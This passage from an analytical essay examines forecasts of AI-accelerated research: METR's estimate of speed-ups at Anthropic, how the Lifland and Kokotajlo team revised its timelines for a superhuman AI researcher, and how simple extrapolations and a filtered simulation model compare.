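The tenfold figure depends heavily on the second step. If labour had twice the weight of experiment compute, the required rise would be about 3- to 5-fold before the third step. If it had half the weight, the rise would be 8- to 27-fold. The figure's agreement with the polls is therefore weaker support than it seems.

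Under the same formula, growth in other inputs might explain part of the acceleration. Suppose ordinary spending and hiring had made experiment compute and research labour each 1.5 times as high as their earlier trends implied. The contribution from algorithms would then be 1.5 times as large. If training compute normally contributes three quarters as much as algorithms, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast without any help from AI, which would account for a third of the acceleration METR measured. These figures are invented, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that could replace them. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because experiments, staff and data are separate inputs.

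In May, before METR's investigation, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether the jump at Mythos came from an unusually large rise in training compute that could not continue. METR's estimate covers a longer period and more models, so it is stronger evidence of a lasting change, but it doesn't rule out a one-off contribution from Mythos.

### A result the model had nearly excluded

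On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They added roughly 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to the normal pace of 1. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026 had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive on the team.

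The team had lowered its estimate of this effect in December 2025, which pushed its forecast dates three to five years further into the future. If METR is right, that revision made the model's most important input less accurate, and Kokotajlo's intuition, which he had set aside in favour of the model, would have been the better guide.

A smaller acceleration would reduce the surprise. Applying the same 80% to METR's figure for all developers gives a speed-up of 1.3, with a range of 1.1 to 2.5 across METR's alternative analyses. Lifland and his co-authors also had to explain a reversal. In August, they judged AI's contribution to research to be one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind AI 2027, but in November they put it five months ahead of the scenario.

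They responded by shortening their timelines. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of the forecasters now expected one during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### Simple checks and a filtered model

Because the structural model had failed to anticipate the result, Lifland and colleagues compared it with several simpler calculations.

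| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | sometime in 2027 |
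| Structural model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 |

The research-taste calculation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, and gives July or September depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The labour-uplift method gives the latest date. Its exponential growth may be too slow if AI takes over more of the work, but the staff reports it starts from may be too high.

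The fourth method builds on the observation that each additional ECI point now seems to speed up research by more than the last. If the staff's reports are accurate, AI was already helping noticeably a year ago, and the method gives December 2027. If AI was hardly helping then, the whole speed-up happened within a year, which makes the trend steeper and the date five months earlier. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep improving its own software ever faster without more computing power.

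To filter the structural model, the forecasters kept its equations and input ranges, then selected the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and those that did have unusual inputs. In the median one, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matches that of a median human researcher, a higher starting level than the straight-line method usually assumes. The simulations also let each gain speed up the next. Both differences bring the date forward, so the filtered median is at least five months earlier than any simple forecast that gives a date.

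The filter's results depend on which speed-ups the simulations must match. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but in many of the simulations that passed the first filter, the speed-up had risen even faster.

Filtering simulations to match a noisy estimate can also overcorrect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true speed-up is either 1.2 or 1.7, with prior chances of 96% and 4%. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely when the truth is 1.7, the chance of 1.7 rises to 29%. The report would have to be 24 times as likely to produce even odds. Treating it as exact would set the chance to 100%. But a surprise this large is also a reason to distrust the model that supplied the 4%, so the example doesn't show that the forecasters should have kept most of their old view. They looked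 for the cause of the surprise but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, the filtered simulations come from a model that is known to have an error whose source hasn't been identified.

The six methods also do not give independent forecasts, because several rely on data from the same year at Anthropic and two use the same staff reports. If Anthropic's progress was unusual, or if the poll results are exaggerated, most of the forecast dates would shift together.

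### Extending the faster year

Extrapolating a constant trend missed the change of pace. According to dprkay, METR's newer trend line rises by 29 AECI points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15. Someone who extended the old line from October 2025 would have expected about half of the following year's gain, and someone who forecast no change would have expected none of it. The structural model included the cause of the acceleration, but it assigned so little probability to an effect of this size that it would not have helped much.

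Extrapolating from the new trend risks an error in the opposite direction. Cotra uses the term "naive extrapolation" for the calculation that compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. That calculation assumes the pace will keep rising, but the evidence for the current pace covers only one year at one company.

The table gives four assumptions about the next year. The last column applies a rough rule for the ECI, five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, to the AECI.

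| October 2026 to October 2027 | Gain in points | 80% horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the earlier pace | 15 | 8-fold |
| Continue at 1.63 times that pace | 25 | 32-fold |
| Continue at the past year's pace | 29 | 56-fold |
| Double the pace again | 58 | 3,100-fold |

The second row follows from dprkay's fit, in which part of the past year's gain was a jump. Its forecast is only a little below the third row's after one year, but the difference compounds. The fourth row assumes the same proportional speed-up as last year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

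For a pace that has held for one year, the Lindy rule gives a 57% chance that it will last nine more months, until July 2027, and a 38% chance that it will last until mid-2028. The rule uses none of METR's findings, so it can't replace a forecast, but it shows how much the simple extrapolations depend on a trend with a short history.

The forecasters also assumed that companies would not deliberately slow down, but Anthropic has since postponed its next pretraining run. A longer delay could make the 2027 dates wrong even if the model of AI research is right. The first chance to compare the forecasts is in February 2027. The filtered model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then, while every simple method that produces a date gives a later one. Such a system would first appear inside a company, so outsiders may again have to rely on evaluators whose evidence they can't see.
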